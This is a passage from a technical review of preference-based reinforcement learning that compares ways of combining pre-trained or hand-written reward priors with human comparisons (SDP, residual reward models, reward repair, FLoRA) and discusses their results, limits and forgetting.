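In the first phase, the program takes recordings of poor behaviour, usually 50,000 steps of random movement, and labels every step with the lowest reward the task allows, such as zero. Nobody has to judge the recordings. The reward model then learns to predict these labels by regression. Most of the labels are wrong, but only slightly, because the true reward for random movement is usually close to the minimum.

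In the second phase, the recordings go into the policy's buffer, and the agent acts and trains, usually for 5,000 to 20,000 steps. Only this new experience goes into the pool from which the program draws comparisons, so the user doesn't have to label behaviour that the reward model already scores low. On a door-opening task, Muslimani and Taylor confirmed that the agent visited a different range of states after this phase than in the original recordings. After the second phase, the usual training loop begins, which includes rescoring old experience.

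They added SDP to PEBBLE and three related algorithms and tested each on nine simulated tasks with scripted teachers. To make the comparison fair, they gave the ordinary versions the same recordings. SDP significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse. The average final result was lower with SDP in only three of the 36. With PEBBLE, the results included:

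| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 100 | 174 points | 490 points |
| Locking a door | 500 | 38% | 80% |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Hammering a nail | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |

Each figure is an average over only five runs, and the drawer results varied a lot between runs.

Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people, some of them from outside computer science. Seven taught a simulated pendulum to swing up and balance, using 40 comparisons, and 12 did the same for a pole on a moving cart, using 48. Three people did both. Each participant trained one agent with SDP and one with PEBBLE. On both tasks, SDP did significantly better in either final performance or learning speed. These tasks are much simpler than using a robot arm, and the researchers chose them because they need few comparisons. Still, the study is stronger evidence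 about human users than most of the field offers, since fewer than half of the 45 earlier studies that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed had tested their method on anyone besides the authors.

Part of SDP's benefit may come from evening out the reward model's random initial scores, as Verma and Kambhampati's method does by training on a constant. But the real recordings also matter. When Muslimani and Taylor replaced them in the first phase with random numbers, again labelled zero, the final results on the walking task were significantly worse. Using either phase alone also worked less well than using both.

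SDP depends on the recordings showing poor behaviour. In one test on a running task, Muslimani and Taylor used recordings from a fully trained agent and labelled them all with the minimum reward. SDP failed, as one would expect when a prior gives its lowest score to the behaviour the teacher wants.

Recordings with a little useful behaviour seem to do less harm. In three other tests, the data came from agents partly trained on related tasks, such as standing when the new task was walking. These agents had reached about 15% to 20% of a fully trained agent's score and had presumably learned something useful for the new task. SDP worked about as well with this data as with poor data from the new task itself.

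A mixed set of recordings could cause trouble in the door example. Suppose the recordings come from failed attempts to grip the handle, but in a few of them the arm bumps the door shut. SDP would label those bumps with the minimum reward, even though they are close to the shove the user wants. It would also keep the recordings out of her comparisons, so she could correct the score only if the new policy happened to bump the door again. Muslimani and Taylor tested recordings that were mostly poor and recordings that were entirely good, but not the range in between. Gradually adding good behaviour to the recordings would show how much SDP can tolerate.

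## Fixing the prior and learning a correction on top of it

An engineer can also leave a pre-trained reward model as it is and train a second network to correct its scores. Cao and colleagues call the combination a residual reward model. The second network starts with fresh weights, so it avoids the stall their fine-tuned reward hit on Button-press. But it can correct the pre-trained model's errors only if the comparisons reveal them.

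### Adding a correction to a frozen reward

The total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'_\psi\big(s,\, a,\, r^0(s,a)\big)$$

where $r^0$ is the prior reward, which never changes, and $r'$ is the correction, a neural network with weights $\psi$. A tanh keeps the correction between −1 and 1 at every step. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the sum of the two, so the correction learns mostly from comparisons that the prior gets wrong or finds close.

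The correction network also receives the prior's score as an input. This adds no information if the network could compute the score from the state and action, but it makes some corrections much easier to learn. The network can cancel the prior by outputting $-r^0$, or reverse it by outputting $-2r^0$. Without the extra input, it would have to learn to reproduce the prior, which may be a large neural network.

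The rest of training follows PEBBLE's loop, but only the correction network learns from the labels. Cao and colleagues skip the exploration phase because the prior already guides the robot, so the policy trains on the total reward from the start. Every 5,000 steps (less often for walking robots), the teacher compares 50 pairs of segments.

They tested three kinds of prior:

- Hand-written rewards. For the robot arm, one formula rewards a short distance from the object to the goal, another rewards a short distance from the hand to the object, and a third adds the two. For a walking robot, the formula rewards an upright torso.
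- Rewards written by GPT-5. For sweeping a puck into a hole using camera images, the code puts 90% of the weight on bringing the hand to the puck's starting position and 10% on bringing it to the goal.
- Rewards learned from demonstrations with AIRL. An agent trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations. AIRL then ran for as many steps as the preference training that followed on the robot-arm tasks.

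### Results with a helpful prior

In the first version of the study, Cao and colleagues ran each method five times on five Meta-World tasks, with a scripted teacher and up to 10,000 comparisons. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, so methods that learn earlier score higher.

| Prior reward | Pressing a button | Sweeping a puck | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 71% | 28% | 64% |
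| Object to goal | 76% | 32% | 70% |
| Hand to object | 87% | 49% | 76% |
| Both distances | 88% | 49% | 78% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 74% | 41% | 71% |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 91% | 80% | 89% |

The distance from hand to object was a much better prior than the distance from object to goal, probably because the second gives no guidance until the arm touches the object. Cao and colleagues recommend choosing a prior that rewards the first thing the robot has to do.

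They later extended the study to eight simulated tasks with ten runs each, including walking tasks for two-legged and four-legged robots. GPT-5's rewards worked best of the three kinds on the robot-arm tasks, but on the walking tasks the robots learned more slowly with them than with the hand-written reward.

PEBBLE gets no prior information in these comparisons, so the results mainly show that a good prior helps. They don't show that freezing the prior and learning a correction is the best way to use it. The comparison with fine-tuning does test this, but it covers only one task and one prior. A fairer baseline would give PEBBLE the same information in another form, for example by training its policy on the prior reward before collecting any preferences.

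Some of the priors also needed little correction. Cao and colleagues report that a robot can do well on most of the arm tasks by training only on the sum of both distances. On the harder task of unlocking a door, policies trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised the success rate to 100%.

The correction made an even bigger difference when the robot had to learn from camera images. In this setting, the hand-written priors could use the hand's position and the initial layout, but not the object's current position. Policies trained on these priors alone succeeded almost 0% of the time, while the residual models learned both tasks tested, pressing a button and sweeping. Averaged over training, PEBBLE succeeded 60% of the time at pressing the button and 2% at sweeping. The residual model whose prior rewarded moving the hand to the object's starting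 position succeeded 75% of the time at pressing the button and 45% at sweeping.

A prior learned from demonstrations did even better on images, at 90% and 66%, but it came with a pre-trained encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features. When Cao and colleagues gave every method this encoder, the residual models with hand-written priors outperformed the one with the learned prior. PEBBLE still did badly at sweeping, so the encoder alone doesn't explain the residual models' advantage.

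### Fewer labels

The prior should matter most when labels are scarce. Cao and colleagues tested this by cutting the number of comparisons per session, with these success rates at the end of training:

| Prior reward | Button, 5,000 labels | Button, 2,000 | Button, 1,000 | Sweeping, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 94% | 85% | 59% | 38% |
| Object to goal | 97% | 96% | 84% | 63% |
| Hand to object | 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
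| Both distances | 97% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 71% | 76% | 46% | 79% |

With either of the two best priors, the robot learned to press the button from only a fifth as many labels, with almost no loss in performance. But with the prior learned from demonstrations, it did worse on this task than PEBBLE, which uses no prior, at all three label budgets. Cao and colleagues suggest that this prior didn't guide the robot well enough, which left more for the correction to learn. That could explain why the prior didn't help, but not why the results were worse than PEBBLE's. One possible reason is that the residual model has no exploration phase. When Cao and colleagues set the prior to zero on the door-unlocking task, the residual model did slightly worse than PEBBLE, and they blamed this on the lack of exploration.

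The results with this prior are also erratic. With 5,000 labels in total, the success rate was 71% when the teacher gave 25 labels every 5,000 steps but 93% when it gave 50 every 10,000 steps. Each figure comes from only five runs and is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. This makes the average less sensitive to a single odd run, but it can also hide an occasional run in which the prior badly misleads the robot.

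A thousand comparisons is still a lot for learning to press a button, since STAR used 100 and no prior data. The residual method can also work with small budgets. When Cao and colleagues added it to MRN, a more recent algorithm than PEBBLE, the combination did better than MRN alone on the button task with 100 comparisons.

### Wrong labels and human labels

Cao and colleagues also used two of the faulty scripted teachers from B-Pref, the one that samples its answers and the one that flips some of them (here 10% or 15%). On Button-press, again averaged over training, the results with the first teacher and with 10% of answers flipped were:

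| Prior reward | Sampled answers | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 75% | 18% |
| Object to goal | 75% | 17% |
| Hand to object | 86% | 34% |
| Both distances | 86% | 33% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 69% | 35% |

The sampling teacher did little harm because it mostly makes mistakes on close pairs. The other teacher is just as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one, and no reward function can explain such labels.

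The correction could easily outweigh the frozen prior here, which would let users overrule the prior but would also leave the robot exposed to careless labelling. If distances are in metres, moving the hand 10 cm closer to the button changes the prior by 0.1 per step, whereas the correction can change the difference in reward between two positions by almost 2.

In one test, five human volunteers provided the labels, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The screen showed each segment's true total reward above the clips to help with pairs that looked equally good, and the instructions discouraged ties. Cao and colleagues describe a pair for which most volunteers chose the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy, so the volunteers weren't simply copying the numbers, but they could still follow them when unsure. A person teaching a robot something new wouldn't have these numbers,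 so this study is weaker evidence about human labels than it first appears.

### On a real robot arm

For the tests on a real Franka arm, Cao and colleagues trained the policies in simulation with scripted labels and then transferred them to the robot. In the first version of the study, each success rate covers three training runs with 20 attempts each:

| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | Residual reward model |
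|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 50,000 | 33% | 45% |
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a cube to a goal | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push a cube to a goal | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it to a goal | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it to a goal | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

The residual model's lead was small for reaching and pushing by the end of training, but PEBBLE never learned to pick up the cube.

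Each prior in this test was part of the true reward behind the labels. For pushing and carrying, the true reward combined the distance from hand to cube with the distance from cube to goal, and the prior was the first of these distances. For reaching, the true reward was the distance from hand to cube, and the prior was that distance along one axis. The table therefore shows how much a correct but incomplete prior can help, but not what happens when the prior favours the wrong behaviour.

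### Priors that reward the wrong thing

To test a misleading prior, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, so it rewarded the robot for keeping its hand away from the object and the object away from the goal. A policy trained on this reward alone failed, but with a correction added, the robot learned to press the button every time.

For the first 30,000 steps, most of the total reward came from the negated prior. By 50,000 steps, after about 500 comparisons, the total reward agreed with the true reward on nearly every pair. The correction soon became larger than the prior, and the policy began to improve.

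The correction worked less well in the same test on unlocking a door. It reduced the harm from the negated prior, but the robot learned more slowly than with PEBBLE, which uses no prior.

Cao and colleagues explain the recovery by noting that a negated reward is still informative. The network can learn that segments with lower prior scores tend to be preferred, then correct the prior everywhere with that one rule. This makes negation an unusually easy error to fix. In the door example, the prior is right about most things, including that the door should end up closed, but wrong about how shoving compares with using the handle. A rule based only on the prior's score can't fix that without also changing the scores that were right, so the network needs comparisons that include shoves.

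GPT-5 made a more natural mistake when it wrote the reward for a two-legged walker. The task's own reward multiplies its terms for posture and speed, so a robot that stands still earns very little. GPT-5 added the terms instead, so a robot standing still at the right height could get half the available reward.

The reward also gave almost no incentive to start moving. Its speed term was a bell curve centred on 1 metre per second, with a width of 0.25. With the usual formula for such a curve, speeding up from 0 to 0.25 metres per second raises the term from almost nothing to about 1% of its maximum. An agent early in training that stumbled forward would lose more reward from its worse posture than it gained from its speed. The reward also penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second, which isn't a mistake in the task.

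Cao and colleagues write that the robot learned more slowly than with the hand-written reward because the correction had to cancel part of this prior before it could help. The hand-written reward only rewarded an upright torso, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged walking. A less detailed prior can therefore be the better choice. GPT-5's reward did score good walking above standing still, so an engineer who checked it only on finished behaviour would probably have missed the problem.

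### How far the correction can go

The tanh limits which errors the correction can fix. For two actions $x$ and $y$, the gap in total reward is the gap in prior reward plus the gap in correction. Each correction lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the two corrections always differ by less than 2. If the prior scores $x$ at least 2 points above $y$, $x$ keeps the higher total reward however many times the user picks $y$.

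Cao and colleagues give the example of a prior that gives a car 10 points per step near its goal, −1 near an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the user wants the car to wait outside the goal area because someone is standing there. The correction can only lower the goal's score to just above 9 and raise the score elsewhere to just under 1, so the car still scores far more at the goal. In some tasks, the correction could offset one large score by adding a little reward at many other steps, because the policy maximises the total. That doesn't work here because the prior rewards the wrong behaviour at every step.

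The remedy is to rescale the prior to match the correction. The rewards that GPT-5 wrote for the camera tasks, for example, always lie between −1 and 1. If an engineer knows a prior's lowest and highest scores, she can fit it into this range with

$$r^0_{\text{new}} = 2\,\frac{r^0 - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} - 1$$

In the car example, the gap between the goal and the open road shrinks from 10 points to 1.8, so the correction can now reverse it. The penalty for being near an obstacle also shrinks, from 1 point to 0.18. An untrained correction with random scores of about that size could cancel the penalty, so the car may hit more obstacles early in training.

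Even after rescaling, the correction can't fully reverse a prior that uses the whole range from −1 to 1. If $W$ is the distance between a prior's lowest and highest scores, the correction can subtract at most $2/W$ times the prior. The most it can achieve is a reversed reward with a strength of $2/W - 1$ relative to the original:

| Range of the prior, $W$ | Strength of the reversed reward |
|---|---|
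| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 1.9 | 5% |
| 2 or more | No reversal |

The first version of the study left distances unscaled, and on a tabletop they mostly stay below a metre, which probably helps explain why the negated prior was correctable. An engineer could instead rescale the prior to run from −0.5 to 0.5 to leave room for a full reversal, but it would then give weaker guidance early on.

Rescaling also requires knowing the prior's minimum and maximum values. These may not be obvious for a reward learned from demonstrations, so the engineer has to estimate them from recorded behaviour. A behaviour missing from the recordings could then get a score far outside the estimated range.

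Large corrections are also hard to learn. To close a gap of 1.9, the correction has to reach −0.95 for one action and 0.95 for the other, where the derivative of tanh is about 0.1. The saturated door reward in the earlier example gives the handle almost 2 points more per step than the shove, so a correction would also have to saturate to make the two equal.

Replacing the tanh with the squared penalty of a Gaussian prior would remove the limit, though large corrections would still be costly.

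### When the prior controls what the user sees

Freezing the prior also doesn't widen the range of behaviour the user can compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested residual reward models on four simulated problems where this limitation matters: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, merging self-driving cars onto a highway, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. Each has a plausible hand-written reward that leads to bad behaviour. On the highway, for instance, the reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp so that traffic already on the highway can go faster.

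Residual reward models did poorly here, even after many comparisons. The tomato problem shows why. The robot should visit all the tomatoes, but the prior also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, where the tomatoes only look watered. Under the first policy, the robot heads for the sprinkler and passes a few tomatoes on the way. The teacher prefers the attempts that pass more of them, so the correction raises the score of the squares with those tomatoes. Under the next policy, the robot stays in the same area, so it never explores the tomatoes in the top half of the grid.

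Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the method worked for Cao and colleagues because the priors used there led the robot partway to the real goal. The rule about rewarding the first step of a task fits this explanation.

Their own method, preference-based reward repair, also adds a correction to a fixed prior, but it changes both the comparisons and the loss. Every comparison sets an attempt by the current policy against one by a separate reference policy, such as an older controller. The loss adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy:

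$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\text{preferred})^2$$

Here $g$ is the total correction for an attempt, $D^+$ contains the comparisons that the prior ranks correctly, and $D^-$ contains the rest. The first penalty discourages changes where the prior is already right. The second discourages raising the score of the preferred attempt, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the rejected one. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as $D^+$ grows, so the labels increasingly outweigh the prior.

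This method matched or beat every alternative on all four problems by the end of training, and it worked about as well when the reference policy acted at random. Both the new loss and the new comparisons mattered. A residual reward model with just the new loss caught up with the full method only on the highway problem. With the new comparisons and the old loss, the correction in the tomato problem gave high scores to whatever the reference policy did, and the robot stopped exploring the rest of the grid.

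The comparison calls for caution because each result averages only three runs, and because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the tanh limit for the residual reward model but apparently not for their own method. Where a prior gives very large rewards, the limit alone could account for part of the difference. Their explanation of the tomato problem doesn't depend on this comparison.

The new loss works best when the prior's error is to score behaviours too high. In the door example, the prior instead scores the shove too low. Lowering the handle's score can still solve the problem if shoving is the prior's second choice, because the robot then switches to shoving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that one comparison can be enough in a simple case like this, whereas the number of labels needed when comparing random options grows with the number of options. But if the prior ranks 20 other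 behaviours above the shove, the robot may have to try and abandon each of them first. In a version of the tomato problem where the prior penalised three of the nine tomatoes, the method still came close to the best possible result, but it needed more comparisons.

### Weighted rewards and language models

Other researchers treat the prior as a separate goal. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, first train a policy on a baseline reward and then collect comparisons. They look for Pareto optimal policies, meaning that no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. They applied this to a robot moving among people, and *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) describes the result as a smooth interpolation between the two goals. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for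 Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler version, $r = r^{\text{env}} + \lambda_H \hat{r}^H$, where $r^{\text{env}}$ is the environment's reward, $\hat{r}^H$ is a reward learned from people and $\lambda_H$ is the weight on the learned reward. A fixed weight makes sense for a baseline that users shouldn't be able to overrule, such as not hitting pedestrians. It is a poor way to correct a biased prior, because extra comparisons make the learned reward more accurate without giving it more weight. In a residual reward model, the labels train the sum of the prior and the correction, so the correction grows where the prior disagrees with the user, up to its limit.

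For language models, the old reward is often unknown. Li, Zhang and Qiu (2025), in *Q-Adapter*, assume that a pre-trained model already maximises some reward $r_1$, and they want it to maximise $r_1 + r_2$, where $r_2$ represents a new group's preferences. They learn a residual Q-function, which lets them avoid recovering $r_1$. A Q-function estimates the total reward that will follow from a choice, which for a language model is the next piece of text. The residual version captures what has to change in the original model's choices, and a small added module learns it directly from comparisons. In tests with Llama 3.1, Li and colleagues found that this method learned new preferences and kept old abilities better than other methods did.

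*Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) interprets ordinary preference training of language models in a similar way. That training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which has the same effect as adding the original model's log-probabilities to the reward. Text that the original model would almost never write therefore starts with a large negative score. Q-Adapter also keeps the original reward in the sum, to preserve what the model could already do. If $r_1$ causes an unwanted habit, the new preferences have to outweigh it.

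## The opposite failure, forgetting the original task

Someone who teaches a robot a new way to close a drawer still wants the drawer closed. If a few comparisons can change a pre-trained reward model freely, it may learn the new preference but lose most of what it had learned about drawers. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) calls this catastrophic reward forgetting. Its remedy restricts how the pre-trained model can change, which brings back some of the risk of over-regularisation.

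### Closing a drawer from the right

Marta and colleagues study style adaptation, in which a robot keeps its old task but learns to do it the way a user prefers. They pre-trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons for Meta-World's drawer-closing task. They then gave it 200 more comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right side. A scripted teacher labelled these comparisons and got about 10% of them wrong.

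Fine-tuning the whole network on the new labels made it give high scores only to a narrow region of states and actions. A policy trained on those scores learned to avoid the left side of the drawer but no longer closed the drawer reliably. For example, the robot might push the table from the right instead.

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the segments in the comparisons, so it does not stop other scores from changing. Most weights in a network affect the scores of many behaviours, so changing them to fit 200 labels can make correct scores wrong. The softened labels that Bai and colleagues use would probably limit the damage.

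In all these experiments the reward model was pre-trained but the policy started from scratch. Poor performance on the original task therefore can't come from a trained policy losing its skills.

### How low-rank adaptation works

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the pre-trained weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it for language models, where storing a full copy of the weights for every task is expensive. On GPT-3, it cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000. FLoRA applies the same technique to each hidden layer of a reward model:

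1. The program freezes the layer's weight matrix $W_0$. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights.
2. It adds two small matrices. $A$ compresses the 256 inputs into 16 numbers, and $B$ expands those 16 numbers into 256 outputs. The number in the middle, 16, is the rank.
3. It fills $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the reward model starts with exactly its old scores.
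4. It trains only $A$ and $B$ on the new comparisons, with the usual cross-entropy loss.

For an input $x$, the layer's output before its activation function is

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the addition. Each small matrix has 16 × 256 = 4,096 weights, so the program trains 8,192 weights in this layer, an eighth of the original number.

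Only one of the two matrices can start at zero. The gradient for each is multiplied by the other, so if both were zero, neither would ever change. With a random $A$, the first step changes $B$, and $A$ can start learning after that.

The rank limits the kinds of change a layer can make, since the addition can respond to only 16 combinations of its inputs, but it doesn't limit the size of those changes. A low-rank update has no equivalent of the tanh that stops a residual reward model from outweighing a large prior reward. Even with $W_0$ frozen, the added outputs feed into later layers and can change how the model scores behaviour that no comparison covered. But an engineer can always recover the old reward model by deleting $A$ and $B$.

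### What 200 and 400 comparisons changed

The table shows results for closing the drawer, averaged over five runs, with the spread after each ± sign. The original return is the total reward for closing the drawer. The style return subtracts points whenever the arm is on the left, so its maximum is zero. SURF is an earlier algorithm that crops labelled segments to make new ones and uses the reward model's most confident predictions as extra labels.

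| Method | Original, 200 labels | Style, 200 labels | Original, 400 labels | Style, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 3,576 ± 927 | −94 ± 41 | 4,622 ± 59 | −3.9 ± 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 2,971 ± 854 | −18 ± 15 | 3,412 ± 991 | −10.7 ± 5.4 |
| SURF | 3,506 ± 581 | −126 ± 21 | 4,203 ± 403 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Training on old and new labels | 2,432 ± 1,012 | −29 ± 20 | 3,663 ± 361 | −3.0 ± 2.3 |

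With 200 comparisons, FLoRA kept more of the original return than fine-tuning but fitted the new style much worse. The loss in style return is clearer than the gain in original return, because the 76-point difference in style return is larger than both spreads combined, while the 605-point difference in original return is smaller than either spread. With 400 comparisons, FLoRA beat fine-tuning on both measures, although SURF and training on all the labels had slightly better style returns.

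The style return can also be misleading, because a robot that waited on the right and never touched the drawer would get a perfect score. Fine-tuning's good result with 200 labels may come partly from the robot neglecting the task.

Marta and colleagues tested six simulated tasks with two label budgets each. FLoRA had a higher average original return than fine-tuning in all 12 cases and a higher style return in eight. Three of the four exceptions came at the smaller budget, which would fit with the low-rank restriction acting like a strong prior that takes more labels to overcome. Extra labels also reduced forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. On the button-pressing task, fine-tuning's original return rose from 210 with 200 labels to 1,290 with 400.

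On a simulated runner, changing the rank of FLoRA's addition from 2 to 32 made little difference to the style. Giving the addition more weight clearly improved the style and lowered the original return, so an engineer could use this weight to loosen the prior gradually. The study doesn't compare FLoRA with other ways of doing this, such as stopping fine-tuning early or penalising large changes to the model's parameters, so it's hard to tell how much of FLoRA's advantage comes from the low rank itself.

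### A robot dog and a real drawer

The researchers also trained policies in simulation and transferred them to real robots. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, had already learned to follow a person from any direction, and 100 new comparisons taught it to stay on one particular side. An attempt counted as a success if Spot came within 0.5 m of its target position. A near collision meant that its built-in collision avoidance had to take over. Each method had 20 attempts:

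| Measure | FLoRA | SURF | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Near collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average distance from target | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF succeeded in two more attempts than FLoRA, but it had eight near collisions to FLoRA's two. Its failures must also have been severe. Its average final distance was 1.13 m even though 15 attempts ended within 0.5 m, so the other five must have averaged about 3 m or more, in a room 3 m square.

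Fine-tuning succeeded in only 10% of trials, but its average distance from the target was almost the same as FLoRA's, and its 18 failures averaged at most about 0.7 m from the target. Fine-tuning may therefore have shifted where the robot stopped without making it forget how to follow someone, and a slightly looser definition of success could have raised its success rate a lot.

The second test used a Franka arm, which had to close a real drawer slowly. Over six attempts, it pushed the drawer 2.6 cm on average with FLoRA, 1.4 cm with SURF and 0.05 cm with fine-tuning. The arm also moved most slowly with FLoRA, as the new style required. None of the methods closed the drawer completely, which Marta and colleagues blame on differences between the real spring mechanism and the simulated one.

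### How far the rewards moved

Returns depend on both the reward and how well the policy trains, so Marta and colleagues compared the rewards directly. They used the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020).

Two rewards can have very different scores and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every score doesn't change which policy is best. Nor does potential shaping, which, roughly speaking, pays the robot for moving toward the drawer and charges it for moving away again. EPIC first rewrites each reward $R$ so that any shaping cancels out:

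$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards, and the capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewritten rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

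$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. For the drawer task, the distances from the original reward, and the correlations they imply, were:

| Method | EPIC distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 0.216 | 0.91 |
| SURF | 0.257 | 0.87 |
| Training on old and new labels | 0.311 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.327 | 0.79 |

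FLoRA stayed closest to the original reward, but even the fine-tuned model still matched it fairly well on average. The damage may be concentrated in a few important moments, such as when the arm should touch the drawer.

A reward model that learned nothing from the new labels would stay at its starting distance from the original reward, however badly it served the user. A small distance can mean either that the method preserved the old task or that it over-regularised the model. The distance to the sum of the original and style rewards would be more informative, because it would increase if the model forgot the original task or failed to learn the style.

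Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. The limit includes a factor of $16/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,600 for a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, so the guarantee is weak at distances of 0.2 or 0.3. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also warns that the random draws in EPIC's first step produce combinations of states and actions unlike any in a learned reward's training data, so the reward's scores for them can be inaccurate.

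### Training on old and new comparisons together

If the old comparisons are still available, an engineer can train on them along with the new ones. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes this method, called replay, as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting in language models. In Marta and colleagues' tests, replay kept more of the original return than fine-tuning in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was closing the drawer with 200 new labels. FLoRA kept more than replay in 11 of 12 cases without using any old data, but replay had the better style return in seven.

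Replay can bring back over-regularisation when the old labels contradict the new ones. In the door example, suppose the handle beat the shove in 100 old comparisons, and the user has picked the shove in 20 new ones. The best fit to all 120 labels puts the shove's score about 1.6 below the handle's, since $\log(20/100) \approx -1.6$, so the handle stays ahead however long the model trains. The shove would only come out ahead if each new label counted more than five times as much as an old one. The drawer task probably had less of this conflict, because its old labels rewarded closing the drawer from either side.

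When the old data is gone, the old model can generate a substitute. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing a language model's original training data with new text written by the unmodified model. Similarly, a frozen copy of a reward model could label clips of the old task, though it would also pass on its mistakes. SURF may do something like this by accident, since a pre-trained reward model's most confident predictions are likely to be about the old task.

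It also matters which data a program uses to check for forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) studied a common penalty for moving away from the old model, using models that handle images and text. Training applied the penalty to data from the new task, where it failed to prevent forgetting and made the new task harder to learn. The paper's analysis shows that the penalty should use data from the old task unless the two tasks are very similar. In the door example, a penalty measured on clips of shoves would hold down the score the user wants to raise and do little to protect what the model knows about handles.

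### When a low-rank update isn't enough

Marta and colleagues warn that low-rank adaptation may not be enough, even at a high rank, if a model needs large changes or complete retraining. Their experiments didn't test such a case, since a robot could follow each new style and still do its original task. A robot that had learned to open doors and now had to close them would be a harder test. If the low-rank addition can't represent the whole change, the reward model will keep some of its old scores whatever the user prefers.

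The best evidence for this limit comes from language models. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on programming exercises. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA) at rank 16, the model solved 36% of the test problems after four passes through the data, and at rank 64 it solved 42%. With full fine-tuning it solved 50%, which LoRA matched only at rank 256. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, however, the model scored 41% after full fine-tuning and 51% after LoRA at rank 64. The changes made by full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than people usually choose for LoRA.

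Rank mattered much more for Llama 2 than for the simulated runner. One likely reason is that rank 16 restricts FLoRA's small network much less than it restricts Llama 2. The full rank of a hidden layer is at most 256 in FLoRA's network but can be 4,096 in Llama 2.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) doesn't always protect old abilities either. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), some choices of $\alpha$ and learning rate made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning, even when both learned the new task equally well.

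Training a second preference into the same added weights as the first can weaken the first. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on comparisons about helpfulness, then continued training the same low-rank matrices on comparisons about harmlessness. The model's learned margin in favour of helpful answers fell by 69%. In the opposite order, the margin for harmless answers fell by 24%, and on another dataset it grew. The frozen weights stayed the same, but the first preference was stored in the matrices that kept changing. Giving each user a separate pair of matrices would avoid this, as long as the robot doesn't have to satisfy several users at once.

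*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also restricts learning to a small set of directions in a reward network's weights, but it keeps a probability distribution over them, which indicates which changes the labels support. *PrefPI* (2026) adapts a pre-trained robot policy using the attempts that a user prefers. It has no reward model, so reward forgetting can't occur, though the policy could still forget the original task. PrefPI cut the average time to finish a task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds while keeping the success rate above 90%.

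### Why fine-tuning stalled in one study and forgot in another

Cao and colleagues found that a fine-tuned reward model for pressing a button barely changed. Marta and colleagues fine-tuned one for the same Meta-World task, and it changed too much. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Fine-tuning that stalled | Fine-tuning that forgot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prior | 50 demonstrations | 20,000 comparisons |
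| Loss | Changed after pre-training | Cross-entropy throughout |
| New comparisons | Up to 5,000 | 200 or 400 |
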